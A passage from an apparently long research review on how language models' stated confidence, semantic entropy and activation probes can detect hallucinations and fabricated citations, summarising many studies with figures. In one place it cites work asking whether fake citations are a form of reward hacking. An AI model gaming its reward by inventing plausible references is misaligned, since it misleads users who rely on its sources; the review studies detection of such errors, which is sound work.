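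One group of questions asked for exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on them. Giving a page number in a citation requires similar recall. Another group was practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Here the stronger models usually gave a confidence of 25%, the right figure for a pure guess. It is obvious that few people could know the kiosk's colour, but a request for five papers on a topic contains no sign that the model remembers only two.

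Small models' stated confidence is much less useful. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), instruction-tuned models such as Google's Gemma-3-4B took a hard test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and was 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

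Calibration can also vary by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on a general-knowledge test in English and several African languages. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the average calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can therefore be wrong even when its activations contain a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contained a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but that this estimate was almost unrelated to the direction in the activations that governed stated confidence. When the researchers steered stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. A stated confidence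 of 95% in a fabricated citation is therefore poor evidence that the model had no internal signal that the citation might be false.

### Has the gap narrowed?

*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the term *generation-verification gap* for the difference between how well a model produces facts and how well it checks them. Measuring this gap requires care, because if 10% of a model's answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. As models make fewer errors, a self-check has to become more accurate to be useful.

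In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved faster than answering as models grew, which widened the gap between the two. For references, the evidence since then is mixed. GPT-5.4 judged entries better than GPT-5.1 did, and the two Claude models did better still. But Opus 4.7's yes-or-no verdicts, treated as scores, have an AUROC of about 0.88, almost the same as GPT-4's on its own titles in 2023. The two tests are too different to show whether today's models are better at recognising their own inventions, since many of the newer test's errors are subtler.

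Better recognition would not necessarily reduce fabricated citations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. For recognition to reduce fabrication, a model has to check a reference before giving it to the user.

Some evidence suggests that extra reasoning helps models recognise invented references. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of a set of papers, with low and high reasoning effort and no search. At high effort, more of the references could be matched to real works. The model may have recognised and rejected doubtful references while reasoning, but it may also have recalled more real papers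 or chosen more famous ones. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve self-assessment, though. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation in which every model overestimated its chances of success, and reasoning models did no better than others.

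## What does semantic entropy detect, and what does it miss?

A model's stated confidence is often unreliable, so researchers also look for uncertainty in how much its answers vary when a question is repeated, as Agrawal and colleagues did with authors' names. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this idea into a general method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

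Semantic entropy is meant to detect *confabulation*, defined as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, because it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### From repeated answers to a number

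Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. The simplest way to apply it to a model's answers is to treat each wording as a separate possibility. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would then count as three different answers, and a model that is certain of the capital would look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by grouping answers by meaning before they calculate the entropy:

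1. They sample ten answers to the same question from the same model.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the main tests) compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, adjusted so that long answers do not look less likely just because they are long.
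4. They rescale the group probabilities to sum to 1 and compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

When a model's developer does not reveal token probabilities, a *discrete* version of semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each group as p(c), and it works about as well.

Suppose a model has written a reference, and someone asks it ten times who the first author is. In discrete semantic entropy, a name that comes up three times has p = 0.3 and contributes −0.3 × ln 0.3, or about 0.361 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the entropy.

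| Ten answers | Group sizes | Sum | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different people | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.361 + 2 × 0.322 + 3 × 0.230 | 1.70 |
| One person nine times, another once | 9, 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |
| The same person every time | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ten samples, semantic entropy is highest when every answer names a different person, at ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy over exact wording would also be 2.30 if all ten answers named the same person in ten different ways. The entropy in the last row is 0 whether the name is right or wrong.

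### How well it finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school maths problems). Each model answered in a single sentence, and GPT-4 judged the answer against a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

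| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

The classifier learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and it did worse when test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labels, so it doesn't have this problem.

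These scores cover all wrong answers, including errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors, because a method designed to detect only confabulations beat methods that can also detect other errors. All six models are now obsolete, so the proportion may have changed.

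Some of the method's errors came from how it grouped answers. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Long answers

A biography contains many claims, so sampling it again would mix uncertainty about the facts with harmless changes of subject. For example, one version might describe the person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false.

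For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over the six questions. These scores separated false claims from true ones better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

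GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions, even though they were based on its own claims. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers gave that question the maximum entropy. Part of the score therefore came from refusals rather than variation among the answers. Some refusals may only reflect poor questions, since badly targeted questions were the main source of error in the procedure.

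The same procedure would suit references, because each field, such as the authors or the year, makes a separate claim.

### Reading semantic entropy from activations

Sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computation per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to estimate semantic entropy from a single run. For each training question, they recorded a model's activations at one layer and one token, then sampled ten answers and computed the entropy. They labelled each question as high or low entropy, which didn't require checking whether the answers were right, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

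The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well using activations from the last token of the question, so information about how much the answers would vary was present before the model generated anything.

A probe could score well just by recognising the type of question. BioASQ, for example, contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they have few possible answers. To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues took trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something close to the model's uncertainty and not only to the topic.

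The probes also predicted which answers were wrong. On types of questions that were not in their training data, they beat probes trained directly on correctness by about 2 to 11 AUROC points (on a 0 to 100 scale). They did not perform as well as full sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations than correctness is, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it.

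Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of why this information would be there so early. They define the model's confidence as the share of samples with the most common meaning. Suppose a base model's confidence is 70% on some group of questions, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by making that answer less likely on those questions. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, which would close the gap. But to make the adjustment, the model needs some estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

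Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and leave the rest as a conjecture. Their experiments, on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, fit its predictions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first, perhaps because a model cannot easily predict what answer its reasoning will produce. Post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated either.

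If the theory is right, a base model uses an estimate of its own uncertainty only to set how often it gives each answer. A single response can still contain a name that the model would produce in three runs out of ten, without indicating that the other seven would differ.

### The same mistake every time

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic. Such errors can come from false statements in the training data or from faulty reasoning.

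Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four models and two datasets. They called an error *self-consistent* if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied. The table shows the range of AUROCs.

| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
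|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which the researchers selected because the samples agreed. The score can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary while these errors do not. The results for P(True) and the probe are more informative. Both methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probe still did much better than guessing. Activations may therefore contain signs of an error even when every sampled answer is the same.

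Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Adding a probe on a second model's activations, recorded while that model read the answer, improved detection of these errors for every model tested. This fits Naser's finding that a reference is more likely to be real when several models produce it.

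### Post-training makes answers more alike

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers from the post-trained model fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is then 0 whether the answers are right or wrong, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better, at 0.603.

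Post-training seems to be responsible. On a smaller set of questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers with a single meaning 1.0% of the time, and the post-trained version 28.5%. But the rate was only 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B, so it depends heavily on how a developer trains the model. The 40% figure also depends on how software groups the answers. Liu grouped them by shared word pairs, and grouping them by similarity of meaning raised the figure to 79%.

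Several researchers have tried to recover a signal when all the samples agree. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's *logits*, the raw scores it computes for each token. Converting these scores to probabilities preserves the differences between them but discards their overall level, and Ma and colleagues found that using the level improved detection. According to Liu, the gain is 13% where all the answers share one meaning. Semantic entropy does no better than chance in those cases, so a gain of that size still leaves a weak detector.

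### Confident errors by models that know the answer

A model can also repeat an error when it is able to give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in three steps:

- They selected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling.
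- They put new text before each question and selected the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test.
- They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and by semantic entropy. They chose the threshold for "certain" that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

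Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These errors weren't random. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 16.7%, compared with 2.7% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Post-trained models were more confident in their errors than base models. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low failed to prevent many of these errors, and the method based on the variety of sampled answers did worst.

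The 10% to 40% is a share of errors that the researchers deliberately provoked on questions the models could answer, so it doesn't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use. The Alice and Bob prompt says that Alice is the smarter student and has Bob answer the questions, so a wrong answer might be a reasonable continuation of the story. The child's request doesn't have this problem, and it produced confident errors too.

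*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), checked whether the models held the right answers. The researchers steered the models' activations towards correct answers, reasoning that this can only work if a model has the knowledge. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models had seemed to know, and less than 8% on the others. The difference supports the researchers' way of sorting the questions, though most of the errors in both groups remained. In this study, 9% to 43% of cases were confident errors that the models made despite having the knowledge.

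Fabricated citations do not quite fit this pattern, because an invented work has no correct authors for the model to give. The closest equivalent would be a model that can name a real paper on the topic but confidently invents one instead.

### After the first invention

Uncertainty can also fade within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models and found that uncertainty about the next token jumped at the start of the first false claim, then fell by half within one token. Once the false claim is part of the text, the model continues from it as it would from any other premise.

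Later false claims were therefore harder to detect. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one. These later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). The evidence doesn't establish Chakrabarti's conclusion that this kind of error is invisible to the model itself, because both measures depend on the model's output probabilities and its activations might still carry a signal.

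In a reference, uncertainty may likewise be easiest to detect at the start of an invented detail. A model may be uncertain about an author's surname but not about the rest of the name that follows, so a check on the later tokens would detect little uncertainty.

### Varied answers that are not errors

Semantic entropy can be high even when a model's answers are correct. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that a question may have several valid answers. If someone asks ten times for a paper on customer segmentation, a well-informed model could name ten different real papers, and the entropy would be at its maximum. For references, the method therefore needs questions with only one right answer, such as who wrote a given paper.

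Answers can also be compatible without being equivalent. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the reverse is not true, so the standard method puts them in separate groups and counts them as disagreeing. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* proposes tracking these logical relations. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) scores how similar each pair of answers is. This helps with longer answers, which often all differ slightly. When they do, the standard method puts each answer in its own group, and discrete semantic entropy has the same value for every such question.

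With small samples, the discrete version of semantic entropy tends to err in the other direction, giving values that are too low. If a model were equally likely to name any of 20 authors, the true entropy would be ln 20, about 3.00, but ten samples can never give more than ln 10, about 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this. It also suggests that such measures are better understood as measuring how diverse a model's answers are, which may or may not reflect errors.

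### Does the model consult its own instability?

High semantic entropy shows that a model's answers to a question are unstable. As with the repeated author queries, it doesn't show that the model takes this instability into account, because software compares the runs afterwards without giving the model the result.

Farquhar and colleagues write that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". The biography test supports the second part, since GPT-4's direct judgement of its claims was a less accurate guide to their truth than the variation in its answers. In the first part, Farquhar and colleagues use "know" in the same weak sense as Agrawal and colleagues.

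The probes show that a single run does contain information about this pattern. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain why activations could reveal more than answers. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and the meanings of its answers depend on those probabilities. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. In their example, a very small model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a maths question, so semantic entropy would miss the error, but the model's activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

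Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can report this information themselves by asking them to summarise the range of answers they might give. A good summary might be "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille". To score a summary, the researchers removed a word from a fresh answer and had a second model predict it, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. If the summary is faithful, the two predictions should match.

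Even reasoning models did poorly at this. But when the researchers sampled answers first and gave them to the model, it could summarise them faithfully. So the models seem to have lacked a way to turn the information in their activations into an accurate description of their own uncertainty.

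## Can a fabricated reference be detected from a model's activations?

Even if a model describes its own uncertainty badly, researchers can look for that uncertainty with a probe trained on the model's activations. Such probes often succeed, but what they respond to is less clear. They may be detecting something like doubt about the reference, or something simpler, such as how famous the cited work is.

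### Training and testing a linear probe

The activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, so p, the probe's estimate of the chance that the reference is fabricated, would be σ(0.7), or about 67%.

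Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels that researchers have given to references they checked. The language model itself stays the same. Many researchers prefer linear probes because they are simple. A complex classifier might compute something that the language model never did, whereas a linear probe can only pick up information that is already fairly easy to extract.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for a couple of thousand examples, even random labels, so a good score on the training references is little evidence that it can detect fabricated ones. Researchers therefore test it on references it hasn't seen.

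A probe should be tested on references from different questions or topics than the ones it was trained on. Chen and colleagues prompted each model 24 times per topic, so the same paper could appear in many of the lists. If they had split the references at random, copies of one paper would have landed in both the training and test sets, and a probe could have scored well by recognising the paper or by learning that references on a certain topic are usually wrong. They therefore kept all the references on a topic together, with 80% of topics for training and 20% for testing. Some leakage is still possible, since a famous paper can appear under two related topics.

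### From simple sentences to long answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a fact about something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded two models' activations for each sentence, trained a small neural network on five topics to classify sentences as true or false from those activations, and tested it on the sixth.

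Average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. When asked directly whether the sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7B was right only 54% of the time. So its activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford". For Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the answer itself. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. The signal weakened as the model wrote, then peaked at the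 answer.

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes did not work across different kinds of task. A probe trained on factual questions worked on other factual questions, but on tasks that needed other skills, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, probes did no better than simple measures based on output probabilities. The researchers conclude that models have several distinct encodings of truth rather than a universal one.

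Both studies used isolated statements or questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. Their training prompts included requests for references and questions about court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each detail as supported or not. The probe scored every token, and each detail received the highest score among its tokens, because an error may be limited to part of a detail, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

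On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real details, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones. These figures cover all kinds of invented details, so the result for citations alone might differ. The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and when the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

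One result from Obeso and colleagues complicates the idea that a probe measures a model's internal doubt about what it is writing. When a model read text written by another model, the AUROC of the probe trained on the reading model was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on that model's own text. These probes were used with small adjustments to the model's weights, which improve detection. A model reading another's text has no memory of guessing at the content, so much of the signal must come from how the content relates to what the reading model knows. Detection was also better when the reading model was larger. This signal is still relevant to fabrication because a model also processes its own text as it writes, but it is closer to finding a name unfamiliar than to remembering having made it up.

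### A separate signal for each field?

Chen and colleagues applied the method to references. They put each reference generated by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a standard format with a tag around every field, then ran it through the model again. They trained a separate linear probe for each field. The author probe, for example, used only the activations at the authors' names to predict whether the author list was wrong.

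All five probes worked on new topics, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92 in the main comparison. The best of the model's 64 layers varied by citation field. The author probe peaked at 0.935 in layer 46, and the title probe at 0.888 in the last layer. The DOI and venue probes stayed near 0.88 and 0.82, respectively, in most layers. The year probe peaked at 0.830 in layer 2 and declined to 0.790 by layer 62.

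Results from the early layers suggest that the probes may be relying partly on the text itself. The year probe worked best at layer 2, where a model has done little processing, and the author probe scored at least 0.892 at every depth. Models might be wrong more often when they write certain years or list a certain number of authors. Naser's text-only classifier did about as well on a different set of references. Researchers would need to test the probes and such a classifier on the same references to find out how much the probes add.

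Chen and colleagues then applied each probe to the other fields. For example, they tested whether the author probe's scores on the activations at the year predicted a wrong year. The AUROCs in these cross-field tests were between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing. They conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately. If so, Qwen may have separate signals for names, dates and other fields, without a single state that corresponds to "this reference is invented". That would fit references like the RFM example, in which only some parts are real.

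The test doesn't quite establish this, because names and digits produce very different activations whether or not they are correct. A probe fitted to one may fail on the other even if the model also has a shared signal. Training a probe on several fields together and testing it on a new one would be a better way to look for a shared signal. The separation also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes transferred between fields noticeably better.

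The activations come from the model reading each finished reference in a new format, so they don't directly show what happened when the model first wrote it.

### Changing the neurons

To test whether these signals affect what the model writes, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons associated with errors and then changed their activity. They measured each neuron's contribution as

CETT = |a| × ‖W‖ / ‖y‖

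where a is the neuron's activation, W the weights through which it feeds into its layer's output, and y that output. A high value means that the neuron accounts for a large part of what the layer produces. They averaged these values over the tokens of each field.

They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so only the most useful neurons remain. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that had nonzero weights in more than 60% of the runs. Of these, they kept only the neurons whose higher activity was associated with errors. This left between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles). When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, no neurons met these criteria, so the original selection is unlikely to be due to chance.

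Finally, they had the model write new references while they multiplied the activations of one field's neurons by 0 to suppress them or by 4 to amplify them. As a control, they also suppressed randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Suppressed | Amplified fourfold | Random neurons suppressed |
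|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in every citation field. Chen and colleagues regard this as their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors (p = 0.031, the lowest value their test can give with five fields). But the control suppressed random neurons without amplifying any, so the experiment can't rule out that amplifying any few dozen neurons fourfold would do similar damage. The title result in particular looks like general disruption, because with the title neurons amplified, the model got no author lists right and only 2.4% of DOIs.

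Suppression is the more interesting test, because random damage is unlikely to improve a model's accuracy. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, hardly changed for DOIs, and fell slightly for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references (two styles, ten topics and five references per prompt), so each gain amounts to about six references.

Targeted suppression did better than random suppression in four fields and tied in the fifth, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.062). Part of that advantage comes from how badly the random control did, losing 16 points on titles. Switching off a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million should do very little, so a loss that large may mean that these measurements are noisy.

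The neurons were not very specific to their fields either. Suppressing the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as suppressing the author neurons did, and slightly lowered year accuracy. The experiment is some evidence that error-related activity affects what Qwen writes, but much weaker evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for inventing each part of a reference.

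### Truth in general and citations in particular

If a model's activations encoded truth in a general way, a probe trained on ordinary statements should also detect fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* as part of a larger study, following a plan registered before the data existed. The citations came from answers by Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to questions about science, medicine and US federal case law. After automated checks, 2,363 citations counted as fabricated and 2,224 as real. Citations with only a metadata error counted as real.

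Naboulsi trained the general probe on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated new statements of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored 0.434 on the citations. When Naboulsi shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe 20 times, the scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is consistent with chance and doesn't show that the probe had the order backwards. No other layer scored above 0.528.

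A second probe was trained on half of the citations and tested on the other half, which came from different questions, with an AUROC of 0.886. So the activations contained information about which citations were fabricated, but the probe for true sentences couldn't detect it. This fits what Orgad and colleagues found across tasks. It also means that evidence from true-or-false sentences, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, can't be assumed to apply to references.

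Models fabricate more when a question is hard, so the citation probe might only have been detecting hard questions. Naboulsi tested this by estimating each question's difficulty from how readily the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave any citation when asked the question in four ways. A probe trained to predict this difficulty from the same activations was almost useless for detecting fabricated citations, scoring 0.522. On the obscure and unanswerable questions, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe scored 0.530.

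This control is weaker than it looks. With four attempts per question, the difficulty estimate could take only five values, and by itself it barely predicted which citations were fabricated (0.504). Real difficulty presumably predicts fabrication much better, so the estimate probably missed most of it. The control also doesn't account for the wording of the citations, or for broad differences between, say, court cases and medical reviews, which appeared in both halves of the data.

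The result also comes from a single small model, which Naboulsi ran in compressed form. Naboulsi had planned the main test for a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 but lacked the computing budget. Unlike Chen and colleagues, though, Naboulsi recorded the activations with the original prompt and answer in place, so they better reflect the model's state as it generated the answer.

Naboulsi concludes only that a signal correlated with fabrication can be decoded from this model's activations. The registered plan rules out claiming that the model represents or "knows" that a citation is fake.

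### Is the probe measuring truth?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a more general objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. It was right about scientific facts 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such statements, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Even after they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy reached only 53% to 60%.

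A score below 50% suggests that the classifier was responding to whether the main words belong together and giving too little weight to the "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann argue more broadly that many properties coincide with truth in any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence. A probe may be detecting "true and commonly believed" or "found in textbooks" instead of truth, and it would score just as well until someone tested it on sentences where that property and truth differ.

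References avoid some of these difficulties. They contain no negations, and whether a work exists is usually clear and checkable. A probe also doesn't have to isolate truth to be relevant. If a model processes invented references differently from remembered ones for any reason connected with what it has learned, that is evidence against the view that nothing inside the model distinguishes the two. But a probe could still be detecting how often a work is cited rather than whether it exists. Existing works tend to be better known, so such a probe would do well on most test sets. The most useful test cases would be real papers that almost nobody cites and invented references that use famous names.

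Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe's output reflects what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate verdicts that play no part in the model's own processing.

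Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Harding, for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition. Chen and colleagues' changes to the neurons are relevant to the second, but have the weaknesses described above. None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of the truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is largely an empirical question.

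### Recall or truthfulness?

Cheang and colleagues argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something. To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model to complete more than 12,000 factual sentences, then sorted the wrong answers by cause. For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject of the sentence (such as "Barack Obama") to the point where the model answers. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*, meaning it came from a link the model had learned. Otherwise it was *unassociated*. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

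They then tested how well several methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The method in the last row uses no information from inside the model. It counts how many people look up the subject on Wikipedia, and it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as a probe does. A high AUROC on a typical mixture of errors may therefore reflect little more than the model knowing less about obscure subjects.

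The difference also affected how well Llama could learn to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. When Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline the questions that had led to its unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it the same way on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

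Much of this objection is best accepted for fabricated citations. A model has no stored record of an invented work, so a signal that it is recalling nothing is close to what a fabrication detector needs. If probes mainly detect failed recall, they should work better on references than on many other kinds of error.

Some results also suggest that the activations reflect more than recall. The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is poor but better than chance, while the two methods that ignore the activations did no better than chance. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes caught many errors that a model repeated in every sample, and these were presumably often associated errors. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers was also built in, because associated errors are defined as those where blocking the subject had as large an effect as it does for correct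 answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of information they blocked, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the process.

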